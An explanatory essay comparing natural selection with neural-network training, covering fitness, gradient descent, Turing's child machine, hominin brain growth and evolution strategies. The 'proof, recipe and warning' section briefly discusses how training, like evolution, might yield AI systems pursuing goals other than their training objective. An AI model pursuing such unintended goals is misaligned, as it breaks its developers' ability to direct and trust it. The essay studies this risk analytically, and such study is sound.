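# Human evolution as a model for building artificial intelligence

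## What would it mean to use evolution as a model for building AI?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, by favouring traits that led to more descendants. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train their systems in months, towards targets that people write down. Since at least 1950, researchers have compared the two processes to argue that machine intelligence is possible, to look for a way to build it, or to predict how it might go wrong.

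### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences affect how many descendants individuals leave. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*: individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (unequal reproduction). Charles Darwin gave the example of a wolf with unusually long legs, which runs faster, catches more prey, starves less often and so leaves more pups, which inherit its long legs.

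The advantage compounds over generations. Suppose that 10 wolves in a population of 100 have long legs, that each leaves three surviving pups while each of the others leaves two, and that pups always inherit their parents' leg length. Long-legged wolves then go from 10 per cent of the population to about 14 per cent in one generation and over 86 per cent in ten. No wolf had to want long legs or know what they were for. Darwin argued that many rounds of this process, acting on one trait after another, could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

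Lewontin's conditions summarize evolution by natural selection well enough for a comparison with AI, but they are a poor definition of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have found populations that evolve without meeting the conditions, such as when two variants leave the same number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast. They have also found populations that meet the conditions but don't evolve, because selection keeps the mixture of types stable.

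Fitness is the measure of success in this process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) defines it as an organism's expected number of offspring. Biologists calculate this number, and an animal does not perceive it or need to. This definition makes it hard to explain animals like the worker honey bee, which has no offspring and spends its life feeding its mother's larvae. In 1964 the biologist Bill Hamilton addressed such cases with inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by how closely related they are.

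*Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin, 2024) gives an example in which an animal has three offspring, one of them thanks to a neighbour's help, and helps the neighbour have one more than it otherwise would. The animal's ordinary fitness is three. Its inclusive fitness excludes the offspring due to the neighbour's help, which leaves two, and adds the neighbour's extra offspring multiplied by their relatedness, *r*. If the neighbour is a full sibling, *r* is one half and the total is 2.5. The same way of counting gives Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours a helpful trait when *rb* − *c* is greater than zero, where *b* is the number of offspring the recipient gains and *c* the number the helper loses. Relatedness here means similarity compared with the population at large, so helping an average stranger adds nothing to inclusive fitness.

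### How developers train an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by brain cells, that turn an input such as a sentence into an output such as the next word. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The weights make up most of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains that developers specify an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm, rather than a person, finds the parameters. The objective is the quantity that training is set up to raise or lower, usually a measure of error.

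The usual algorithm is gradient descent. It measures the error on some examples, computes how each parameter affects that error, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. The new parameters are θ − α∇L(θ), where θ is the old parameters, L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and α is a small step size. With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.1, a parameter of 3.0 becomes 2.8. Training repeats this step many times.

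The first and longest stage of training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text written mostly by people. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that this scales well because the correct answer is the next word, so nobody has to label the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

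Developers then refine the result, in part by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores for its behaviour. The rule that assigns these scores is called the reward function. Hubinger and colleagues give a very simple example, in which a program moving through a maze scores 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. For language models, the score may come from human preferences between answers, or from an automatic check that mathematics or code is correct. Training makes behaviour that scores well more likely and behaviour that scores badly less likely.

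### The outer loop and the inner loop

An animal's behaviour depends both on natural selection, which shaped its brain over many generations, and on what that brain learns during the animal's lifetime. Computer scientists describe such arrangements as nested loops, with a slow outer loop that shapes the learner and a fast inner loop in which it learns.

Some machine learning methods have this structure by design. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses one of them, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, to explain the parallel. The inner loop takes a network with starting weights θ and trains it on a task with one step of gradient descent. The outer loop then adjusts θ so that, across many tasks, the network does well after that one step. It thus produces a good starting point for learning, and evolution faces the same kind of problem in tuning organisms to the environments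 they will meet.

The inner loop does not have to change any weights. *AI-GAs* (2019), a proposal for algorithms that would themselves generate AI, describes networks whose weights change only between "generations". Within a lifetime, only the network's pattern of activity changes, which can be enough for it to learn a new task.

The loops also interact. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) describes the Baldwin effect, in which learning steers evolution. If every generation has to learn some useful skill, selection favours individuals born closer to having it, and part of the skill gradually becomes encoded in the genome. Later generations learn it faster and more reliably but lose some flexibility.

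It is less clear where an ordinary language model fits in this scheme. One reading treats gradient descent as the outer loop, in the place of evolution, and the finished model as the counterpart of the brain. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks), argues for a different mapping, in which the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained model. Engineers then take the place of evolution. Much of the disagreement over what evolution can teach about AI arises because writers use different mappings, often without saying so.

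### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a version with both loops in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wanted a computer to pass the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that a computer would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play satisfactorily. Since he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded none of their work. He thought a quicker method was desirable.

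Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He observed that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that something like it would be easy to program.

Nobody could expect to get the child machine right on the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, try to teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing explicitly compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. The experimenter builds and rebuilds the machine in the outer loop and teaches it in the inner loop.

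Turing expected his process to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to judge sooner. The experimenter is also not restricted to random changes, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it". Turing's scheme keeps the cycle of variation and selection but departs substantially from evolution by having the experimenter direct both, which makes it closer to animal breeding or ordinary engineering than to a blind process. He still recommended some randomness in the learning itself. Where many different behaviours would satisfy the teacher, random search can beat a systematic search that starts in a region with no solutions. He also noted that evolution has no way of keeping track of the combinations it has already tried.

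Turing considered teaching the machine through punishments and rewards. It would be built so that a punishment signal made whatever shortly preceded it less likely to recur, and a reward signal made whatever led up to it more likely to recur. These definitions, he noted, do not presuppose that the machine has feelings. The method is recognisably reinforcement learning. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

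Turing thought that punishment and reward could at best be part of teaching. If the teacher communicates only through them, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. The maze program has the same limitation, since a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of a run carries at most one bit of information, however long the run was. Turing proposed adding "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language.

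Present-day training supports Turing on this point, though the method differs from the one he described. A language model learns most of what it knows through pretraining on text, where every word supplies a correction, and reinforcement learning then trains a system that already has language. Turing's blank notebook was a fair guess about the starting network. But a model reads far more than a child does, and Turing had assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

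### Proof, recipe and warning

People appeal to evolution in support of quite different conclusions about AI, and it helps to give them names.

Evolution can be used as a *proof* that intelligence can be built, because it produced intelligence through a blind process, with no designer and no understanding. Some writers go further and argue that engineers, who can plan, should do at least as well as blind search. The relevant evidence is about whether human intelligence was a likely outcome of evolution or a fluke, and whether computers can do what brains do. How people actually build AI has little bearing on the argument.

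To use evolution as a *recipe* is to copy it. *AI-GAs* argues that the outer-loop approach is attractive partly because an outer loop on Earth created animal brains that learn efficiently from little experience, though it adds that the outer loop in a computer need not be evolutionary. Erden would instead use findings from evolutionary developmental biology (the study of how changes in the way organisms develop shape their evolution) to remedy faults such as the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge when they train on something new. The case for using evolution as a recipe depends on what such methods have produced, what resources they required, and whether ordinary engineering would have achieved the same results sooner.

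Evolution can serve as a *warning* for AI development. Selection for reproduction produced people who want many things other than reproduction, and training might likewise produce systems that pursue something other than their objective. Hubinger and colleagues make this comparison, but in a footnote they call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. The human case shows that such a mismatch is possible, but showing that it is likely in AI would require evidence that whatever caused it in humans also operates in training, or direct evidence of what trained systems pursue.

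Evolution can be a good model for one purpose and not for another, and flight is the standard example. Birds proved that heavy things can fly, and the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds. But *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* points out that they and later engineers built aircraft without breeding generations of flying machines and keeping the best. The essay predicts that AI will be developed the same way, with people designing the learning algorithm and using automated search only for a few adjustable settings.

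That is an argument against using evolution as a recipe for building AI, but the warning still applies. Gradient descent is an automated search for parameters that score well, whether or not anyone meant to imitate evolution, so it also raises the question of what the resulting system pursues. Despite its objections to the analogy, the same essay predicts very difficult problems in matching a system's goals to its training objective, however people build the system.

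## How did natural selection produce human intelligence?

The human and chimpanzee lineages split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, according to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025), which compared the genomes of living apes. For roughly the first four million years after the split, the species on the human side, called hominins, had brains not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Most of the growth in brain size came in the last two million years.

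### The timeline and the cost

Brains rarely fossilise, so researchers measure the space inside the skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists average volumes for the known species. The chimpanzee average is 405 millilitres (ml).

| Species | Approximate date | Average volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml |
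| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million years ago | 609 ml |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million years ago | 825 ml |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 years ago | 959 ml |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 (or earlier)–40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml |
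| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | before about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, modern | recent | 1,330 ml |

The early rows are based on very few skulls, one for *Sahelanthropus* and four for *A. afarensis*. If the genome dates are right, *Sahelanthropus* lived before the split and was not a hominin.

The human brain reached its present size surprisingly early. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains of 1,375 and 1,467 ml, though Tattersall and colleagues doubt that they belong to our species. An Ethiopian *Homo sapiens* skull from about 160,000 years ago held a brain of around 1,450 ml. Average brain size has fallen by about 11 per cent since the Ice Age.

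Researchers disagree about the pace at which human brains grew during evolution. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) reports two bursts of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change before and between them. Tattersall and colleagues also see jumps, mostly when new species appear. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues analysed 285 skulls against 1,000 possible family trees in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024). They found that brain size relative to body size increased gradually within each species, and faster in later species.

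The pace of brain expansion is evidence about its cause. Tattersall and colleagues think that competition among members of a species would have produced smooth growth, so they take the jumps as evidence against a social explanation. Püschel and colleagues think the acceleration fits a feedback in which larger brains made social life, culture or language more complex, and this in turn favoured larger brains. Their analysis is the more thoroughly tested of the two because it allows for errors in dating and classification, but the fit doesn't show that this feedback occurred.

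Larger brains have serious drawbacks. According to *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, the brain makes up about 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses about 20 per cent of their energy. Large heads also make birth harder, and large brains take longer to grow, so children need care for longer.

Natural selection doesn't favour intelligence as such. A larger brain could spread only if its owners left more descendants despite its costs, or if it was linked to another trait that had this effect. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. It was about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 ml, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated tools.

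### Why larger brains might have paid

According to ecological explanations, a larger brain may help an animal eat better when it has to remember where fruit ripens, dig up roots or cope with an unpredictable climate. Comparisons across living species give this some support. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet consistently predicted brain size in primates, and that home range size did in carnivores. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, found a strong effect of foraging methods on brain size across 1,886 bird species. But *Collective action and the collaborative brain* cites studies in which several measures of diet and habitat did not correlate with the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. It also reports that climate and parasites predicted hominin skull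 volume much less well than population density did.

That last result favours social explanations, in which intelligence evolved for dealing with other people, such as outwitting rivals, keeping allies and judging whom to trust. This idea is attractive because social problems get harder as everyone gets cleverer, unlike physical problems such as eating a tough root, so the growth of intelligence has no obvious stopping point. The comparative evidence is mixed, however. Chambers and colleagues found some support for the role of sociality in primates, while Hardie and Cooney found that the effects of social bonding and territoriality in birds ran against the hypothesis.

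Sexual selection is another possible explanation. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that wit, music and storytelling work somewhat like a peacock's tail: they attract mates and take considerable resources to produce. This would explain talents with no clear use in survival. But when one sex does the choosing, the displayed trait usually becomes exaggerated in the other, and men and women differ little in general intelligence. Miller answers that both sexes were choosy, which is possible but very hard to test with fossils.

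A fourth explanation is learning from others. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models brains as stores of information that individuals can work out for themselves or learn from others. A larger brain is more useful when there is more worth learning. Throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters support the hypothesis, because they first appear during the time of *Homo heidelbergensis*, whose brain was much larger than its predecessors'. The evidence against it is that some australopith (a relative of *A. afarensis*) was making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, yet Tattersall and colleagues find no growth in australopith brains afterwards.

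All these comparisons leave it unclear what caused what. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that if large-brained species live in large groups, group life may have favoured larger brains, or brains that grew for some other reason may have made large groups possible. They instead use a simulation in which each female divides her energy between her brain, her ovaries and the rest of her body. Her brain acquires skills, she uses those skills to get food, and the food provides energy for further growth. She faces some challenges alone, some with a partner and some against rivals, in proportions that the researchers set.

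Brains in the simulation grew from australopith to modern human size when 60 per cent of challenges were solitary, 30 per cent were cooperative and 10 per cent pitted groups against each other. Learning also had to remain useful at high levels of skill, which the researchers interpret as a possible effect of culture. Cooperation made brains smaller, because a partner's skills could substitute for one's own.

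In the simulation, selection enlarged the brain without acting on it directly. The researchers held survival constant and made fertility depend only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Brains grew because, under the conditions above, mutations that enlarged the brain also tended to increase the number of follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a by-product of selection for fertility.

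This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, as they acknowledge, and might not hold if clever individuals also lived longer. They also chose the mix of challenges to reproduce known adult brain and body sizes, so the match with those sizes is weak evidence. Because the simulated females reproduce by cloning, the model cannot test sexual selection.

### What was never in the genes

A larger brain explains only part of what people can do, because they learn much of it from others. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* defines culture as information that individuals acquire from others of their species and that can affect their behaviour. Many animals have culture in this sense. Human culture is also cumulative. People improve on what they learn, until the result is something no one could have invented alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared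 this to a ratchet, which turns forward and doesn't slip back.

*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* summarises an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich about bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Thorough soaking and toasting make the root safe. A clever cook who tried skipping a step would notice nothing wrong, because the amount of cyanide that causes harm over many years is too small to taste. The practice protects people only if they copy it faithfully, including the parts that seem pointless.

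Cumulative culture can also change much faster than genes. At 25 years a generation, the last 10,000 years amount to only 400 generations, and in that time people went from foraging to cities, writing and mathematics. Some genes did change, such as those that let many adults digest milk, but reading and algebra spread by teaching. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's argument that the capacity for culture evolved because culture can change this quickly.

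Henrich's critics give more credit to individual minds. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans evolved to reason about cause and effect and to pool the results through language. On this view, culture accumulates because intelligent people keep improving it. Manioc suits Henrich's argument because its harm is slow and invisible, whereas someone who makes a better bow can see the arrow fly further. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) instead emphasises social structure, arguing that the skills behind cumulative culture evolved in the networks of hunter-gatherers, who live with unrelated people and move often between camps.

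Each of these accounts needs genes that build an unusually good learner, but they disagree about how much of the learner's later ability comes from its own reasoning. An attempt to copy evolution that repeated only the genetic process would therefore produce, at best, something like a newborn child. The rest of an adult's abilities took whole populations of teachers and learners to develop. Language models get much of this directly, through pretraining.

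### How many lives it took

People who compare evolution with AI training sometimes say that evolution needed billions of individuals to produce the human mind. The usual calculation divides six million years by 25 years a generation to get 240,000 generations, then multiplies by 10,000 breeding individuals per generation to get 2.4 billion.

The figure of 10,000 is an effective population size, which geneticists estimate from DNA. It is the size of an idealised population, constant in number and mating at random, in which chance would change gene frequencies as much as it does in the real one. *Inferring Effective Population Size and Divergence Time in the Lithuanian Population* gives about 10,000 for humanity and notes that the effective size is usually much lower than the actual number of individuals.

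Changing the dates makes little difference. The genome estimates for the split give 220,000 to 252,000 generations, and assuming 20 years per generation instead of 25 would give 300,000. The population size matters far more. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* found that some human gene variants are too old for the population to have always been so small. Its model has an effective population size of 100,000 until about a million years ago and 10,000 since. The first five million years would then contribute 20 billion breeding lives (200,000 generations × 100,000), and the last million only 0.4 billion.

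Yoo and colleagues estimate an effective size of about 198,000 for the common ancestors of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, which also suggests that 10,000 is too low for the early part of the period. But in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) found signs that our ancestors split into two populations about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. Such a split can leave traces in DNA that look like a change in population size. "Billions" is therefore a fair description, but any figure from 2 billion to 20 billion is defensible.

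Even the higher figure leaves out individuals who died young, and selection works partly through those deaths. If 100,000 hominins were alive at any one time, with 80 births a year for every 1,000, there would have been 8,000 births a year, or 48 billion over six million years. The population of 100,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real number.

The birth rate comes from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, the source of the well-known estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. That count starts in 190,000 BCE, some 100,000 years after the Jebel Irhoud skulls, and about 108 billion of the births come after 8000 BCE. Nearly all of these people lived after the brain had reached its present size, so the total does not measure how many births it took to evolve the brain. The estimate is also rough. Random Lives' *How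 many people have ever lived?* (2026), a blog post, could not reproduce it and argues that the assumed life expectancy is too low, which would make the number of births too high. The Population Reference Bureau suspects that its method undercounts births.

### One lineage and no second run

We can't tell from these numbers which conditions mattered. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the growth of the human brain as effectively a single data point. Experimenters can breed other animals for larger brains, but the causes of brain growth in those animals may differ from the causes in humans. Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew separately in at least three lineages, in Africa, Europe and Asia, which partly solves the problem of having only one case. But these lineages were closely related and had similar bodies, and their brains may have grown because of something they all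 inherited.

Brain volume is an imperfect guide to intelligence. Tattersall and colleagues date symbolic thought to around 100,000 years ago, well after brains had reached their modern size, and attribute it to the invention of language. That is a reasonable guess, but it is hard to confirm because language leaves no fossils.

This makes evolution hard to copy, because anyone who wants to breed intelligence in a simulated world has to decide what that world will reward. If the social explanations are right, it should probably contain allies and rivals, but cooperation made brains smaller in González-Forero and Gómez-Robles's simulation. If the cultural explanation is right, earlier generations would first have to build up knowledge worth learning. Similar surroundings also did not always lead to the same result. About 300,000 years ago, people with brains of modern size were living in Morocco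 while *Homo naledi* was living in South Africa with a brain of about 512 ml, and nobody knows what made the difference.

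## How does natural selection compare with the training of a neural network?

Natural selection and gradient descent both work through many small changes, and each has a standard equation for one round of change. Evolution strategies, a family of computer methods that imitate mutation and selection, have their own equation.

| Process | One round of change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Δθ = −α∇L | A network's parameters |
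| Natural selection (Lande's equation) | Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄ | A population's average traits |
| Evolution strategies | Δθ = (α/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ | A network's parameters |

Δ means a change, and ∇ means a slope, or how fast a quantity rises as each of its inputs increases. As before, θ stands for a network's parameters, L for its error and α for the step size.

### Selection as a slope

The biologist Russell Lande published his equation in the 1970s for traits such as height, which vary continuously and depend on many genes. In it, z̄ lists the population's average traits, W̄ is its mean fitness and ln is the natural logarithm. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that the slope, which biologists call the selection gradient, points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest. The equation uses a logarithm because selection depends on proportions. If every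 animal left twice as many offspring, no variant would gain on any other. G is a matrix, or grid of numbers, that gives the heritable variation in each trait and how much the traits vary together.

In a simple test using Darwin's wolves, ten wolves in 100 have long legs and leave three pups each, while the others leave two. If *p* is the long-legged share, mean fitness is 2 + *p*, or 2.1 pups, and the slope of its logarithm is 1/2.1, or about 0.476. A trait that an animal either has or lacks has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.09. Multiplying the slope by the variance gives 0.043, so the long-legged share rises from 10 per cent to 14.3 per cent. Counting the pups gives the same result.

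If all the wolves had equally long legs, the variance would be zero and selection would have no effect, however steeply fitness rose with leg length. Gradient descent doesn't need variety, because it calculates the slope of the loss from a single network.

When several traits evolve together, G can also turn the population away from the steepest path. Suppose that beak depth and wing length in some bird have genetic variances of 0.5 and 0.4, with a covariance of 0.3 because some genes enlarge both. Selection favours deeper beaks, with a slope of 0.2, and shorter wings, with a slope of −0.1. Beak depth then changes by 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.07, and wing length by 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. The wings get longer although selection favours shorter ones, whereas gradient descent with a single step size would have shortened them.

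But engineers also reshape the slope before taking a step. Newton's method takes short steps in directions where the slope changes quickly. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts the step for each parameter using a running record of past slopes. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) fits these methods and natural selection into one formula, Δθ = **M**f + b + ξ. Here f is the push towards better performance, **M** rescales it, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In evolution, **M** is Lande's G.

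The formula makes the likeness exact, but it is less of a discovery than it sounds, because a very wide range of processes would fit it. Frank derives it from the Price equation, which splits any change in an average into parts, and he says it is not an empirical hypothesis. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the formula sorts known algorithms into parts without showing what kind of evolution could carry them out. The matrices also differ in practice. Newton's method calculates its matrix from the shape of the error to improve the step, whereas G depends on whatever genetic variation the population has.

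### Estimating the slope from random changes

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the third equation in the table. The method makes *n* copies of a network and adds a random change σεᵢ to the parameters of each, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers from a bell curve and σ sets the size of the changes. It then multiplies each change by its copy's score, Fᵢ, and averages the results, which moves the network's parameters towards the changes that scored well.

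Suppose a parameter is 3.0, the error has a slope of 2, and the score is the error with its sign reversed. If σ is 0.1, then ε = 1 and ε = −1 give test values of 3.1 and 2.9. The first scores 0.2 lower than the original and the second 0.2 higher. Multiplying each score by its ε and adding the results cancels the original score and leaves −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. Dividing by *n*σ, which is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, gives −2, the slope of the score. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter becomes 2.8, as it would under gradient descent.

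Two tests are enough for one parameter, but large networks have billions. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) that, in a simplified case where the score changes at a constant rate, the useful part of each step has length α, while the random sideways part typically has length α√((*d* − 1)/*n*), where *d* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of copies. With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the sideways part is about 15,000 times longer than the useful part. Gradient descent avoids this problem by using backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find the slope for every parameter with roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

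Random testing has an advantage when there is no slope to calculate. Backpropagation needs a score that changes smoothly with the parameters, and many scores, such as whether a robot fell over, don't. Salimans and colleagues point out that averaging the score over random changes to the parameters makes it smooth. Natural selection likewise works on anything that reproduces with heritable differences, even if no one could write an equation for its fitness.

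Evolution strategies also differ from natural selection in that the next parent is an average that the method never tested, while natural selection in an asexual species has to continue from an individual that lived. When Dailey and colleagues tuned language models with this method, the parent kept improving even when every copy scored worse than it did, because the differences between the copies still showed which direction was better.

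### When selection follows the slope

Mutation and selection can approximate gradient descent without anyone calculating an average. A microbe's offspring might each carry a tiny mutation, equally likely to go in any direction. Over a small enough distance, fitness rises at a constant rate, like the height of a sloping field, so a mutation affects survival only by how far it goes uphill or downhill. Sideways movements cancel out on average, so the average survivor lies directly uphill from the parent.

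In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, Whitelam (2026) proves a version of this for a simple algorithm that compares a parent with several mutants and keeps the best. When mutations are very small, the algorithm behaves like gradient descent with added noise and a cap on the size of the slope. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) covers a population of competing types. Selection changes their frequencies in the steepest direction if we measure distance by how much the mix of types changes rather than by raw percentages. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the wolf example makes that correction.

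The microbe argument assumes that fitness depends only on an organism's own genes and stays the same over time, that the genotype can vary smoothly, and that mutations are tiny and unbiased. It also leaves out sex. DNA is a string of separate letters, so the genotype does not vary smoothly at the level of molecules. Grimmer replies that the mathematics of traits such as height has always been continuous, and calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". That is a fair answer for traits that depend on thousands of genes, but a weaker one for traits that depend on one or two.

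Lande's equation allows for sex, but it makes other assumptions. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that the single-trait version relies strongly on the parents' genotypes following a bell curve, which nobody can observe directly. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, biologists also often find that a heritable trait under selection in the wild doesn't evolve, or evolves in the opposite direction from what the equation predicts. One reason is that the trait varies together with others that nobody measured, as the wings did with the beaks.

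### Where the comparison breaks down

Populations also change by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. In a population of 10,000 breeding individuals, drift outweighs selection for any variant with a fitness advantage below about 1 in 20,000. Even a mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, because it starts in one individual, which may die by accident before it breeds.

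Training has random noise too, because each step measures the error on a sample of examples, but genetic drift has a different source and pattern. Grimmer works out how much noise a training algorithm would need to simulate evolution faithfully. The amount is approximately the variance that mutation adds in each generation, minus the change in the variance of the group being tracked. With that noise added, ordinary gradient descent qualifies, and Adam qualifies after a small change to its momentum. The proof applies only to asexual populations, and it shows that training could be made to simulate evolution, which is a weaker claim than that it already does.

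Sexual reproduction also breaks up useful combinations of genes. Suppose two gene variants on different chromosomes help only when an animal has both. An animal with one copy of each, mating with a partner that has neither, passes both to only a quarter of its offspring. The geneticist Sewall Wright thought evolution worked best in small, partly isolated groups, in part because isolation would protect such combinations. Gradient descent doesn't break up a network this way, because it adjusts each parameter with all the others in place.

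The environment may also change while a population is adapting to it. Kopp and Matuszewski describe models in which the best value of a trait moves steadily, as it might under climate change. The population first falls behind this target, which strengthens selection until the population moves as fast as the target and follows it at a constant distance. For example, suppose the target moves 0.05 units a generation, the genetic variance is 0.5, and the slope is one tenth of the distance to the target. The population keeps pace when 0.5 × distance/10 equals 0.05, so it stays one unit behind.

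If the target moves too fast, the population dies out. Kopp and Matuszewski think that populations can usually sustain a change of no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. Training has no counterpart to extinction, since engineers can save a network with a terrible error and resume training it a year later. In pretraining, they also usually keep the objective fixed, though they may change the mix of text.

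Competition damages the analogy more than any of these, because it can make selection reduce a population's mean fitness. A tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light and leaves more seeds, so taller trees spread. Once every tree is tall, each gets the same share of light as before but puts more energy into its trunk. The average tree then leaves fewer seeds than before, even though selection favoured height at every stage.

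In this case the two usual definitions of the selection gradient no longer agree. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, defines it by how strongly each trait predicts relative fitness within the population, which gives a positive value for tree height. The other definition, the slope of mean fitness, gives a negative value because trees do worse on average in a taller forest. *Adaptive landscapes, genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* accordingly uses the slope of log mean fitness for selection that does not depend on how common each type is.

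If people became clever largely by competing with other clever people, natural selection need not have been increasing any fixed quantity for two million years. The closest counterpart to this competition in AI is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Pretraining is much less similar, because the collection of text is fixed.

### How much a generation can teach

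A gradient contains one slope for every parameter, so each training step on a model with 70 billion parameters uses 70 billion slopes. Natural selection gets one number from an animal's whole life, its count of offspring. Evolution strategies also get only one score for each set of random changes they try. Salimans and colleagues ran the method on more than a thousand processors. Each processor had the others' random changes in advance, so it only had to send them a single score.

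A simple bound shows how little information natural selection might supply. Suppose that half of all offspring survive to breed, and that their genes alone decide which half. Selection then supplies at most one bit of information per generation, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If a fraction *f* survives, the bound is −log₂ *f* bits, so a survival rate of one in four gives two bits. At one bit per generation, the roughly 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees give 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, about the length of a short story in plain text.

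The same limit applies to the spread of a single mutation. If half the population dies in each generation and the survivors' offspring replace them, a variant can at most double its share per generation. A population of 10,000 has 20,000 copies of most genes, and a new mutation starts as one of them, so it has to double just over 14 times before everyone carries it. If useful mutations spread one after another, there was time for about 17,000 of them. Accidental deaths, such as those from lightning, would make the true figure lower because they don't depend on an animal's genes.

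In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay uses a simple model to show that sex can speed up gains in fitness. He models a genome as a row of *G* sites, each in a good or a bad state, and defines fitness as the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives. Average fitness rises by at most about one good site per generation without recombination, but can rise by on the order of √*G* with it.

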